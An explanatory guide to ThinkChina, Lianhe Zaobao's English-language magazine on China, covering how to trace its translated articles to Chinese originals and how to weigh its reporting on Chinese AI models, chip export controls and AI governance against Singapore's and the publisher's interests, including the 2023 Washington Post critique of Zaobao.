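# ThinkChina, Lianhe Zaobao's English-language magazine on China, and its coverage of AI

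## What ThinkChina is and how to tell where an article comes from

ThinkChina is a free English-language online magazine about China. Lianhe Zaobao (Zaobao for short), Singapore's largest Chinese-language daily newspaper, launched it on 24 September 2019 and still runs it. Much of the magazine is translated from Chinese reports and columns in Zaobao, and academics and other outside contributors write much of the rest. It gives people who follow Chinese AI, chips or the US-China technology rivalry, but don't read Chinese, access to reporting and arguments they otherwise couldn't read. The writers include newsroom staff in Singapore, university scholars and a Taiwanese collector of old photographs. How far a reader can rely on an article depends a good deal on who wrote it, who employs the writer, and where and in what language it first appeared.

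Zaobao dates from March 1983, when two of Singapore's oldest Chinese papers, Nanyang Siang Pau and Sin Chew Jit Poh, merged. Its daily circulation in 2021 was about 136,900, print and digital combined, according to Lingua Sinica, a website on Chinese-language media. Singapore Press Holdings, a listed company, owned Zaobao when ThinkChina started. In December 2021 it transferred its newspapers to SPH Media, a new not-for-profit company that the Singapore government helps to fund and that also publishes the English-language Straits Times and Business Times. People call both companies "SPH", which can confuse readers of press coverage from 2019.

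### Aims, editors and what changed in 2026

Teo Chee Hean, then Singapore's senior minister and coordinating minister for national security, was the guest of honour at the launch. Teo (2019), in *SM Teo Chee Hean at the launch of ThinkChina*, called Zaobao an "insider" with an "outsider's perspective". He said it was close enough to sense the mood inside China but too detached to see events through an ideology. He recalled that the newspaper group had told him a few years earlier of a plan to translate its China articles into English. ThinkChina went further, he said, by adding pieces from academics at the East Asian Institute, a research institute in Singapore, and from other China specialists.

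Critics of Zaobao dispute the detachment, and a minister's congratulations are weak evidence for it. The speech is better evidence of the magazine's purpose. Teo complained that information about China is often incomplete or contradictory, and that writers' ideology and wishes can colour it. He said Singapore must avoid that.

Lee Huay Leng, who heads SPH's Chinese-language newspapers, put the aim more modestly. *China-focused English e-magazine ThinkChina launched in Singapore* (2019), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, quotes her as wanting to give English-language readers in Singapore and abroad "a sense of the China that we know". About 140 guests attended the launch, including the Chinese ambassador and people from government departments, business associations, embassies and schools. Wong (2019), in *Zaobao's new English online magazine ThinkChina will help S'poreans get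 China*, reported that the magazine would be free, publish daily and take most of its content from Zaobao. The magazine covers China from Singapore, the "little red dot" represented by the dot on the "i" in its logo.

In a description reproduced on PreventionWeb, a United Nations website on disaster risk, ThinkChina promises original reporting, opinion pieces and columns on politics, the economy, society, culture and technology in Greater China, by writers mainly from Singapore, China and other parts of Asia. It also promises "thoughtful curation and meticulous translation". Because editors pick what to translate, ThinkChina is not a cross-section of Zaobao, and a topic missing from the magazine may still have had plenty of coverage in the newspaper.

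ThinkChina's readership looks modest. The magazine lists placings at the 2024 Eppy Awards, a competition for online media, in the category for sites with fewer than one million unique visitors. By comparison, Zaobao claims five million a month in China alone.

ThinkChina's editor is Chow Yian Ping (周雁冰). She was a senior correspondent at Zaobao, where she wrote long features, and has also worked as a museum curator and a television producer, according to *Chow Yian Ping*, a short biography from the South China Morning Post. On 5 November 2026, SPH Media opened an English edition of Zaobao itself. Lianhe Zaobao's Chinese-language report on the ceremony, *《联合早报》正式推出英文版网站 致力向各族群读者传递早报视野* (2026), names Chow as chief editor of both ThinkChina and the new edition. The new edition is part of a wider plan, and Chin (2026) reported in *SPH Media launches multilingual editions of key news titles* that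 the company is using AI to translate its main titles into Singapore's four official languages.

ThinkChina and Lianhe Zaobao's new English site are easy to mix up. On the new site, an AI model translates Zaobao's text and people then check and polish the result, according to the newspaper's launch-day article, *《联合早报》推出英文版网站 用AI跨越语言隔阂 展现华文新闻价值* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026). In *希望不同语文社群理解共同生活的社会*, a column on the new edition, Lee Huay Leng (李慧玲, 2026) recalled that "a very small team" had produced ThinkChina. She also described months of tests on translation systems, including trials in which one AI model checked another's work. ThinkChina's translated articles, by contrast, have carried the name of a human translator. If the magazine also switches to machine translation, readers would probably notice the change first in that credit line.

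A single Zaobao article can now exist in three versions: the Chinese original, a ThinkChina translation and an AI-assisted translation on the newspaper's English site. Anyone quoting the English should note which site it came from. Readers who don't know Chinese can compare the two independent translations as a rough check on a disputed sentence.

ThinkChina's format has changed little. In April 2025 its menu listed politics, economy, technology, history, society, culture, video and cartoons. By November 2026 it had added "Regional", in first place. Technology is the obvious section for AI and chips, but an article on tariffs or sanctions may just as easily be under Politics or Economy. The subject tags at the foot of each article are used across all sections, so they are a better way to find articles on a topic. The site also has newsletters, an events page and a directory of contributors.

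### Tracing an article

Translated news reports come from Zaobao's newsroom and are credited to a named reporter or only to a desk. Translated columns are opinion pieces first written in Chinese by Zaobao journalists or outside contributors. ThinkChina also regularly publishes commentary by academics, who may argue for views the editors do not share. "Why the World Needs the BRI", for example, one of the first pieces, is by Gu Qingyang of the National University of Singapore and supports China's Belt and Road Initiative of infrastructure projects abroad. Interviews carry the interviewer's byline, but the claims are the interviewee's, so the interviewee's interests are the first to check.

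The marks on the page are usually enough to tell these apart. The procedure runs as follows.

1. Read the byline and the author's note beside it, then look in the text for anything the note leaves out. Hsu, in *How I met Xi's top brain, Wang Huning, in Singapore*, is a good case. The note reads only "Historical photo collector, author". In the article itself Hsu Chung-mao tells readers that he and Wang, now one of the top leaders of the Chinese Communist Party, were friends more than 30 years ago. The contributors' directory, which links from the byline, is the next place to try.

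2. Look for a line beginning "Translated by". Hsu's article has one (the translator is Candice Chan), so he wrote it in Chinese. An article without such a line was probably written in English, and there may be no Chinese original to find.

3. Go to the foot of the text. Where Zaobao ran the article first, a sentence there gives the Chinese headline and links to the original. A translator's credit without that sentence may mean that the author wrote in Chinese for ThinkChina itself, or that the piece came from somewhere else. A search for the author's name in Chinese characters can often settle it.

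4. Open the original, and look at its web address before anything else. Zaobao builds the date into the address: Lee's column of 5 November 2026 has "story20261105" in it. The words before the date give the section. "Forum/views" is the opinion page and "realtime/china" is rolling news about China. This is a quick way to tell opinion from reporting when the English version has blurred the line.

5. Compare headline, date and text. A translation program is good enough for finding cuts, because names, figures and subheadings are easy to line up. Attributions and hedges need the closest look. If "according to a company executive" drops out in translation, somebody's claim turns into a fact.

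The last step can run into a paywall, because ThinkChina is free but Zaobao reserves some articles, including Lee's column, for subscribers. Non-subscribers can still see the headline, author, date and opening lines, and can buy single articles.

ThinkChina articles may also be reprinted elsewhere. When ThinkChina started, The Business Times planned to run a selection of its articles every week, according to Marketing-Interactive's *SPH's Lianhe Zaobao eyes English segment with e-magazine on China* (2019). An article that appears in both is one source, so the reprint doesn't corroborate the original.

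### A worked example

ThinkChina's *China’s battle for the narrative on Qing history* (2025) shows how much these steps can reveal. The article is about an official history of the Qing, China's last dynasty. More than 2,000 scholars helped compile the history, which has stalled in political review. The byline is "China Desk, Lianhe Zaobao", so the article is newsroom work with no individual author. Yuen Kum Cheong translated it. The sentence at the foot gives the Chinese headline, 中国升级《清史》话语权争夺战？, and links to an address under "realtime/china" with the date 26 March 2025.

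ThinkChina published the English version on 10 April 2025, 15 days after the Chinese, and the article describes nothing that happened after 26 March. The delay hardly matters for an article on a dynasty that fell in 1911, but two weeks can be enough to make one on AI models or chip rules out of date, so the Chinese date is the one to go by.

The headlines differ too. The Chinese one translates fairly literally as "Is China escalating the battle for discourse power over the *Qing History*?" The English headline turns the question into a statement, drops the idea of escalation, and replaces the title of a particular book with a general subject, "Qing history". It also adds a subtitle, "A matter of national rejuvenation", which has no counterpart in the Chinese. None of this distorts the article, since it does discuss rejuvenation, a slogan of the Chinese leadership. But because the English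 headline is a statement, a reader who quotes it as Zaobao's view would be overstating that view.

The captions of at least two photographs date them to 27 and 28 March, after the Chinese text first went online. ThinkChina's editors most likely chose them, so pictures and captions should not count as part of what the newspaper's reporters wrote.

Readers can tell whether the translator or an editor cut anything from the body only by comparing the English with the full Chinese text, because headlines, dates and captions don't show such cuts.

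Much of the article also rests on other publications, which the credit lines do not show. Its account of how party reviewers attacked the manuscript comes from The Wall Street Journal, which relied on unnamed informed sources. The account was then retold in Chinese in Singapore and put back into English at ThinkChina, so The Wall Street Journal is the right source to cite for it. Likewise, when an AI article in ThinkChina repeats a figure from a Chinese company or a foreign news agency, the source of the figure is that company or agency.

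### Two terms for the AI coverage

Many of the magazine's AI articles concern US export controls, which restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The US Commerce Department issued the first broad set on 7 October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since, so the version an author had in mind depends on the article's date. The articles also often refer to open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so that others can download, run and adapt it, but may keep the training data and methods secret. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release models this way. Export controls can limit the chips these companies train on, but once the weights are public, anyone with enough computing power can run the model, in China or elsewhere. Writers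 disagree about how much the controls slow China down and how far open release makes up for the shortage of chips.

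## Reading and checking its articles on Chinese AI and chips

On that question, ThinkChina has published an essay that puts price first. Yin Ruizhi's *Mythos vs DeepSeek* appeared in 2026 with the subtitle "Why cheap AI could tip the US-China tech race". Mythos is a top-end model from Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. The standfirst, the short summary under the headline, gives the argument in outline:

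1. US products such as Claude may be more advanced than Chinese ones such as DeepSeek.
2. The Chinese products are much cheaper.
3. In the long term, the lower price may make all the difference.

Steps 1 and 2 are claims about the present, which readers can check against test results and price lists. Step 3 is a forecast, which ThinkChina hedges with "could", "may" and "perhaps". It depends on things a price list doesn't show: customers must find the cheaper models good enough for most of their work, US companies must be unable or unwilling to match the prices, and Chinese companies must have enough chips to serve their customers and train the next model.

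ThinkChina introduces Yin as a "technology expert", a label that doesn't identify Yin's employer or show whether Yin has a stake in an AI company. Readers should find out both before quoting the essay as expert opinion.

Other writers have made much the same case, including some who wouldn't welcome the result. Wu (2026), in *Are the US' AI models better than China's?*, an opinion piece for the South China Morning Post, argued that China is reducing the profits of premium AI with models cheap enough and good enough for mass adoption. MERICS, a German research institute on China, described the same strategy as a risk for Europe in *China's AI competition strategy*. It worries that European developers will quickly come to depend on Chinese models and that European talent will end up improving them. But agreement among commentators who start from the same published prices doesn't corroborate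 their forecasts.

### Capability, price and use

A second article, *China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026), has more figures to check. It reports how people in both countries mix US and Chinese models. The Business Times published it on 30 August 2026 with the keyword "ThinkChina". Because the two publications have a reprint arrangement, it is very probably a ThinkChina article, but anyone citing it as one should first find it on the magazine's own site. Two articles are far too few to show what line the magazine takes on AI, if it takes one.

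Liu supports the first step of Yin's argument, on capability. At the end of August, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led several leaderboards, while recent models from the Chinese companies Zhipu AI, Moonshot AI and Alibaba were approaching Claude on multiple tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since, so that ranking is out of date.

The Asia Society, a US non-profit, reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese models launched around Lunar New Year were all within a few percent of the leading US models of the time. A gap of a few percent can still matter. If one model answers 95% of test questions correctly and another 91%, the second makes almost twice as many mistakes. That may be harmless in a chatbot but serious in a long automated task, where one early error can spoil everything after it.

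Liu interviewed two users whose experience is consistent with this. Li Jianian, a Chinese entrepreneur in Los Angeles, runs Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on a local server and finds it as good as Claude for around 70% of his daily work. Cheng Xiao (a pseudonym), a video creator in Chengdu, still considers Claude "smarter" at complex coding. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, so Cheng has been using a virtual private network and paying a middleman to top up his account, which Anthropic has blocked more than once. Two interviews are weak evidence about a market, but the trouble and expense Cheng accepts are better evidence of a real gap between the models than praise alone would be.

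The price difference is also real, but its size depends on the comparison. Liu gives US$4.40 per million output tokens (the fragments of text a model writes) for GLM-5.2 and US$10 for Claude Sonnet 5, which makes the Chinese model 56% cheaper. The Asia Society put the Chinese price at about a tenth of the American one. Both figures may be right, since they cover different models at different times, but an article that says only "much cheaper" could mean either.

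Two more checks apply to any price in an AI article. The first is whether the price will last. DeepSeek launched its V4 model in April 2026 at what MERICS called a promotional price. The second is how many tokens each model needs for the same job. At Liu's prices, GLM-5.2 stops being cheaper than Sonnet 5 once it needs about 2.3 times as many output tokens. Training costs are a separate matter. In *China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals*, published on the technology news site TechNode, Li (2026) wrote that leading Chinese models may cost roughly a tenth as much to train. That estimate covers the developer's spending, and customers may pay more or less than it implies.

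According to Liu's article, OpenAI has cut the prices of GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra by 80% and 20%, and Anthropic has abandoned a plan to raise the price of Sonnet 5. Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Value-for-Money AI Reshapes Competitive Landscape* also describes the leading US labs as turning from performance to cost. The price cuts are a fact, but the claim in Liu's headline that China "is forcing" them is an inference. It is a reasonable one, though falling running costs and the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic would also push prices down.

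The cuts complicate Yin's forecast. They suggest that price matters a great deal to customers, as the essay assumes. But after an 80% cut to Luna's price, a Chinese model that had cost a tenth as much as Luna would cost half as much. If US companies can close so much of the gap with one announcement, Chinese models' lower prices are a weak basis for a long-term prediction.

Chinese models also rank higher by usage than by spending. Liu cites OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there in the month to August were Chinese, but Chinese models took the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 task categories. OpenRouter doesn't count customers who buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI, so its figures probably understate American use. The consultancy Trivium China (2026)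 estimated in April that Chinese AI labs were earning roughly a hundredth of what their US rivals earned.

Whether cheap AI is "tipping" the race therefore depends on the race's goal. The Asia Society essay holds that once good models are cheap and plentiful, the country that uses them most widely across its economy has the advantage. On that view, low revenue is tolerable. If the goal is to build the most capable model, revenue matters much more because it pays for chips.

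### Which chips DeepSeek uses

Chinese companies may not be able to buy enough chips even when they have the money. Trivium China blamed limited computing power for holding back the labs' growth, and noted that the industry had been warning for months that it lacked the chips to serve its customers. The shortage would matter less if Huawei's chips could replace Nvidia's, so claims about DeepSeek and Huawei need careful reading.

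A company that says its AI model "runs on Huawei chips" may have used the chips to train the model, which takes huge numbers of them working together for weeks or months, or may use them only to run the finished model for users, which is easier. Public evidence suggests that DeepSeek has trained models on both Huawei and Nvidia chips. In September 2025 the Taipei Times (2025) repeated a report by The Information, a US technology news outlet, that DeepSeek was training some models on Huawei chips but still used Nvidia's for its largest and most powerful ones. In December 2025 The Information reported that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of Nvidia chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia told the outlet that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek didn't respond.

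That later exchange comes from China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). The page's code lists a Straits Times article as the original. The analyst, Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia, told the news agency AFP that Chinese companies "are still using cutting-edge Nvidia chips to train their models", so all three outlets count as one source for the quotation. Both reports about DeepSeek's training chips go back to The Information. They are plausible, but neither DeepSeek nor Nvidia has confirmed them.

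Broad claims about Chinese chipmaking usually come from people with a stake in the answer. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" the United States. Huang wants permission to sell there, and a strong Chinese industry makes the export controls look pointless. Chris McGuire argues the opposing case in *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a ChinaTalk interview, saying that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that there are signs the controls are working. McGuire worked on technology and national security at the White House under President Biden, whose administration introduced the controls. The chip shortage fits McGuire's view better than Huang's. Poe Zhao of the publication Hello China Tech takes a third position. China Money Network quotes Zhao as saying that Nvidia's chips make top-level AI work faster and easier but "are no longer the only path".

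### Nvidia's H20 and H200 and the export controls

The US and Chinese governments keep changing their positions on Nvidia's sales to China. Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip, to comply with US rules. The H200 is more than six times as powerful, according to MERICS's *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*. The dates below show what an author could have known when writing.

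- April 2025: The Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a special licence to export the H20, and sales to China effectively stopped. The date is from a timeline in Caixin's *US Eases Restrictions on Nvidia H200 Chip Exports to China* (2026). Caixin, a Chinese business news group, marks the timeline as AI-generated, so it is worth confirming elsewhere.
- September 2025: The H20 was available again, but Beijing was spurning it, the Taipei Times reported.
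- December 2025: Washington reportedly offered to allow H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue. A commentary, Caixin's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), called this a diplomatic victory for China and also a sign of how volatile US policy is.
- January 2026: Washington eased its restrictions on the H200.
- April 2026: Beijing was keeping H200s out, which Trivium China called "a huge mistake" that protected chipmakers at the expense of AI companies.
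- June 2026: US regulators had approved sales to some Chinese companies, but the Chinese authorities had still not let domestic AI companies buy, according to Brookings' *Ball game's over* (2026).
- November 2026: Washington announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, as CNA's *Singapore assessing impact of new US chip export controls* (2026) reported.

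MERICS said Beijing was letting a few important AI companies buy H200s while limiting imports, whereas Brookings said it was letting none buy them. Beijing may have changed its policy between the two accounts, or the reports of a few permitted purchases may have been wrong.

Either way, the shortage was partly Beijing's own choice for part of 2026, so an article that blames only US controls is incomplete. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?* describes the Chinese debate over buying American chips. Supporters argue that China will otherwise fall badly behind, while opponents argue that Washington can withdraw any chip it allows, as it did with the H20. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, describes a corresponding debate in the US. Some people want looser controls to keep Chinese companies reliant on American suppliers, while others fear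 that sales would fill gaps in China's own supply. An article on the H200 that gives only one side of the Chinese or American debate is probably advocacy.

The November rule matters most for checking older articles, because it concerns a practice that had been legal. Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, often in Southeast Asia. In the text that China Money Network carried on 10 November, the investor Stephen Wu said, "US export controls restrict where a chip is shipped, not who uses it." His example was a customer in Shenzhen logging in to chips in the Malaysian state of Johor. That example was out of date within about a week, when Malaysia was on the list of countries that need a licence.

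Chinese companies' first reactions were gloomy. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026), in The Straits Times, reported that Tencent and Alibaba had warned of delays and possible cuts to their expansion plans, and that the rule would probably slow the development of Chinese models. These warnings deserve some weight because listed companies don't lightly tell the market that their plans are slipping, though companies also have reason to exaggerate the harm from a rule they want Washington to drop. On 4 December, CNA's *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* (2026) confirmed that Washington still banned all exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China.

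The rule weakens the cheap-AI forecast most for the next generation of models, which Chinese companies have to train with the chips they can get, and for the services they run for customers themselves. Li Jianian's local copy of GLM-5.2 will keep working in Los Angeles whatever happens to data centres in Johor, as will any open-weight model that someone has already downloaded. If the shortage lasts, Chinese AI could stay cheap and still fall further behind, and whether buyers still find it good enough would then matter a good deal.

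### AI rules and standards

Some of the reporting on AI rules that a ThinkChina reader will want is in Lianhe Zaobao, and citations to it should name the newspaper. One example is *中国回应AI"放缓论"倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* (2026), a 15 September news report on China's reply to American calls to slow AI development. The foreign ministry said that AI governance needs "true multilateralism", and that countries or companies would struggle to find workable solutions alone. According to the report, the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, had called the slowdown argument a "Cold War script" aimed at China.

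The second half of the headline means roughly "scholar says China-US AI cooperation must be separated from strategic competition". It begins with 学者指 ("scholar says"), the kind of attribution to look for in any English version.

*China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), an opinion piece in The Straits Times, covers the same dispute. The dispute began with an essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, which described AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, rebuked Amodei on 14 September. That date is consistent with the Zaobao report, in which the ministry responds "again" a day later. Lim argues that Beijing wants an equal say in setting AI standards.

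Chinese state media supply numbers that seem to back this up. Beijing Review's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), a Xinhua report, gives one in its headline. China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) reported that 29 countries had signed the founding agreement of a new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Both figures are evidence that China is putting effort into AI diplomacy, but they don't show how many companies follow the standards or what the signatories have committed to. Readers who find either number in a ThinkChina article can look for the list of standards or signatories behind it.

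## Judging how Singapore's position and the publisher's interests shape it

At ThinkChina's launch, Teo Chee Hean called Zaobao an "insider" with an "outsider's perspective", implying that the newspaper knows China unusually well and doesn't take sides. Its knowledge of China is easy to support, since it has correspondents and writers in Beijing, Shanghai, Chongqing, Taipei and Hong Kong, among other cities, according to a statement reprinted by Mothership (2023), a Singapore news site. The claim of impartiality is harder to accept because Singapore and Zaobao both have a lot at stake in the US-China technology rivalry.

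### The view from Singapore

Singapore's official position is that it wants both American and Chinese technology, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong repeated on 21 November 2026, at the end of a four-day visit to China. Yew (2026), in *Amid US-China tech rivalry, Singapore wants to be open to both*, reported that Wong wants companies to be able to test, use and grow American, Chinese and other foreign technologies in Singapore. During the visit, Singapore and China agreed to cooperate more closely on AI. Staying open to both countries is getting harder, because earlier that month the United States had put Singapore on its list of places that need a licence for advanced chips.

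In February 2025, ThinkChina interviewed Ho Teck Hua, the president of Nanyang Technological University, about Singapore's role between the US and China. George Yeo, a former foreign minister, went further in May 2026, arguing in Lianhe Zaobao's *The AI sector needs more power centres beyond the US and China* that the world needs these additional centres to be safe.

Yeo also thinks Chinese companies are helping small countries gain some independence. In July, Lianhe Zaobao reported his view that even Singapore can adopt an open-source model and use it without opening up its own data. He added that China had once seemed six or nine months behind the United States in AI and might now be only three months behind. In November, the paper reported his warning that as AI spreads, countries can use it to look for holes in each other's critical systems, and that no defence is perfect. This warning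 is hard to reconcile with his argument in May, since more AI powers would mean more possible attackers.

Vivian Balakrishnan, the foreign minister, gave the fullest account of how China's ambitions look from Singapore in a debate about the rivalry on 25 September 2026. His opponent was Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society. *What the West misses when it judges China’s dogged AI pursuit* (Garekar, 2026) reported the exchange for The Straits Times. Balakrishnan said that China had suffered more than a century of humiliation because it missed the industrial revolution, and that it had no intention of missing the next one. The article also includes his admission that he was "projecting into China's motivations".

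Rudd objected that China was building its success on an "unlevel playing field" of state investment and exports. Balakrishnan replied that without subsidies China would still have its scientists and its fierce domestic competition, which produces cheap and efficient models. Rudd accepted this but said that subsidies mattered too, and that the resulting overcapacity was causing a political backlash in the United States and Europe. Garekar's article covers both sides, but its headline presents Balakrishnan's view as a fact that "the West misses".

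Yeo and Balakrishnan agree that China is strong in AI, and neither wants Washington and Beijing to settle the world's AI arrangements between themselves. They differ on the United States. Balakrishnan said Singapore does "not count America out", whereas Yeo has warned that open-source Chinese models could threaten the valuations of the big US technology companies.

Many American writers would reject the idea that a small country can treat the two powers as equivalent suppliers. Dario Amodei, for example, thinks a Chinese victory in AI would gravely endanger the whole world. A Chinese writer would be more likely to object to Yeo's idea that the world needs protection from both powers. A Global Times editorial of 19 July 2026 presents China as the country that broke other countries' monopoly, and Chinese models as an opportunity for poorer nations. Beijing might also dislike Balakrishnan's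 warning that deploying AI too fast could worsen youth unemployment in China and lead to unrest.

Singapore and China are easy to confuse on AI rules because they use similar language, and both say that all countries should take part. But at the United Nations on 26 September, Balakrishnan also called for strict testing before deployment and clear limits on autonomous systems. Lianhe Zaobao reported that he suggested a framework convention on AI safeguards and said any new international body should be able to set technical standards and verify them, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material. The Global Times editorial calls for fair global governance but does not propose that anyone inspect Chinese labs. When a ThinkChina contributor calls for multilateral AI rules, a useful clue to which position the writer supports is whether they want outsiders to be able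 to check China's compliance.

### Public money and readers in China

In February 2022 Josephine Teo, then the communications minister, told Parliament that the government would give SPH Media up to S$180 million a year for five years, with targets that included its reach among young people and readers of languages other than English. The money supports all of SPH Media's titles and gives the company a reason to avoid embarrassing the government. This matters most for articles about Singapore itself, such as those on its data centres, its part in the chip trade, or its dealings with Washington and Beijing.

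Zaobao's readership in China creates a different pressure. The paper went on sale in Beijing hotel bookshops in 1993 and went online two years later, and its site is one of the few foreign Chinese-language news sites that people in China can open. Mahtani and Chandradas (2023), writing in The Washington Post, put its readership there at more than four million a month, almost twice the number of Mandarin speakers in Singapore. Zaobao's reporters told them that the company earns money from this audience through advertising and paid articles. Outsiders can't tell how much, because SPH Media doesn't publish the financial records that its listed predecessor did.

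Radio Free Asia's *Singapore media regime whack-a-mole with Chinese misinformation (Part I)* repeats a 2019 estimate that puts this readership at five million a day. Zaobao claims about five million a month, so "a day" is probably a mistake. Either figure is far above the paper's circulation, which a June 2026 press clipping from Lianhe Zaobao lists as 154,900.

In late 2022, Zaobao began working with SenseTime, a Chinese AI company under US sanctions over the use of its facial recognition technology against the Uyghur minority. The newspaper described the deal as a one-year, non-binding arrangement to explore how AI could improve its visual content and its readers' experience. Unless the two renewed it, the arrangement would have ended around late 2023, and neither The Post nor Zaobao named a product that came out of it. The arrangement is a reason to double-check what Zaobao published about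 SenseTime or facial recognition while it lasted, but only a weak reason to distrust the paper's AI coverage in general.

### The Washington Post investigation

The most serious criticism of Zaobao's China coverage is Mahtani and Chandradas's Washington Post article of 24 July 2023. The Post and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank partly funded by the Australian government, examined more than 700 Zaobao articles from 2022 and early 2023 on topics including Taiwan, Xinjiang and protests in Hong Kong and mainland China. The Post also interviewed ten current and former Zaobao reporters, who all spoke anonymously.

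The Post concluded that Lianhe Zaobao, once known for careful neutrality, now "routinely echoes some of Beijing's most strident falsehoods". It cited denials of evidence of rights abuses in Xinjiang and claims that "foreign forces" had instigated protests. "Routinely" doesn't specify how often this happened, but The Post gave one count in its questions to the newspaper. At least nine stories on the 2022 "blank paper" protests mentioned accusations of foreign interference without a contrasting view.

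The Post also reported that since 2016 Zaobao had run regular columns by at least two Communist Party officials and introduced them only as China affairs commentators. One of them, Deng Qingbo, directs online propaganda and comment at Hunan province's internet regulator. This is the strongest finding because it doesn't depend on anonymous sources or on a judgment about what counts as balanced coverage.

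The reporters attributed this to Zaobao's wish to keep its access to China. Its main page on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, became unavailable there in 2019, during the Hong Kong protests. According to the reporters, the leadership made avoiding further blocks its main priority, and editors kept sensitive stories off the version of the website shown in China. One journalist said the staff were "doubly trapped" between Singapore's censorship and China's.

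Access had also brought the newspaper an exclusive six-minute interview in December 2021 with Peng Shuai, the tennis player who had disappeared from public view after accusing a former top official of pressuring her into sex. In the interview she denied having been assaulted. Some of Zaobao's reporters believed that the authorities had picked the paper because foreigners would trust it more than Chinese state media.

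Zaobao rejected the article as biased and said The Post had left out much of its reply. Li (2023) published the questions and answers in full in *Washington Post article made biased comments & unfair statements*. The newspaper denied that the risk of being blocked decides what it reports, and said it sought "a Singapore media's narrative". It added that its site had been blocked in China several times for long periods. These blocks count somewhat in its favour, since a paper that always pleased Beijing would presumably have had fewer, but they also show that the threat is real.

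Zaobao didn't deny that the two columnists held party posts. It said that it checks writers' backgrounds as far as possible but respects how they wish to describe themselves, and that only its editorials carry its own position. It also said that the views of the Chinese authorities are worth understanding. That is reasonable, but readers can't learn what officials think from a column if they don't know that an official wrote it.

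The government took the newspaper's side. Lui (2023), then Singapore's ambassador to the United States, wrote in *Letter to the Editor* that The Post had wrongly suggested that Zaobao echoes Beijing's propaganda. Lui had earlier been ambassador to China, where he often heard readers praise the paper's balance. He also cited a poll in which 86% of Singaporeans said their government should act in Singapore's interest and not take sides. None of this addresses a specific finding. The poll was about foreign policy, and the ambassador represents a government that helps to fund the newspaper. Tan (2023), in *'We are only in the 2nd round of a 13-round boxing match'*, reported that Chan Heng Chee, a senior Singaporean diplomat, also disputed the allegations.

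Singaporeans have made similar criticisms. The newsletter We, The Citizens complained that Chinese commentators dominate discussion of international affairs on Zaobao's opinion pages, and contrasted this with the wider range of views in The Straits Times. The two newspapers have the same publisher, so if The Straits Times covers China more critically, ownership and government money can't fully explain the difference. Zaobao's readership in China looks like a more likely explanation, and its greater dependence on Chinese-language contributors may also play a part.

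### What carries over to ThinkChina

The investigation was about the Chinese-language newspaper, and the topics The Post named did not include AI, so it is not evidence that ThinkChina's articles on chips or models are slanted. ThinkChina also has less to lose in China than the newspaper does, because it publishes in English for readers elsewhere. Its translated article on the stalled Qing history would have been an odd choice for either publication if the top priority were to avoid embarrassing Beijing, though one article can't settle the question.

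Some of Zaobao's weaknesses can still carry over to ThinkChina. ThinkChina's editors can translate only what Zaobao chose to publish, and the author's note may be as uninformative in English as in Chinese if it describes the writer only as a "China affairs commentator". For a column on Chinese AI policy, searching for the author's name in Chinese together with the words for "party committee" (党委) or "cyberspace administration" (网信办) can help, since such a search would have turned up the positions held by the two columnists The Post identified.

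ThinkChina also inherits Zaobao's sourcing. Zaobao told The Post that official local information is its "primary source" when it reports on any country. Figures on adoption, investment or chip output in coverage of Chinese AI may therefore have come from the Chinese government.

The reporters also told The Post that Zaobao takes more care over balance on matters it considers core to Singapore and publishes Beijing's version of others. If so, its reporting on chips and AI rules should be among its better work, because both affect Singapore directly. Gaps would be more likely in its coverage of censorship in Chinese AI models or the use of AI for surveillance in Xinjiang.

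### One news report compared

Zaobao's report of 15 September 2026 on China's response to the American calls for a slowdown shows how this works on an AI story. Liu Liu's report appeared three days after Amodei published his essay, when Beijing had a clear line. It opens with the foreign ministry's reply and the Global Times's "Cold War script" accusation, but it identifies the Global Times as Chinese official media, which a newspaper passing off Beijing's views as its own would have no reason to do.

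Liu then reports that Amodei made a wider lead over China a condition for slowing down, and called for bans on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking machines. Amodei also wanted to stop Chinese companies from remotely using data centres abroad and from "distilling" American models, which means training a model on another model's output. Liu includes Amodei's support for US-China talks on AI safety, as well as the Global Times's charge that he was protecting a commercial monopoly. Liu also reports that President Trump opposed a slowdown because the United States might lose its lead, which weakens the view that the proposal is a single American plan against China.

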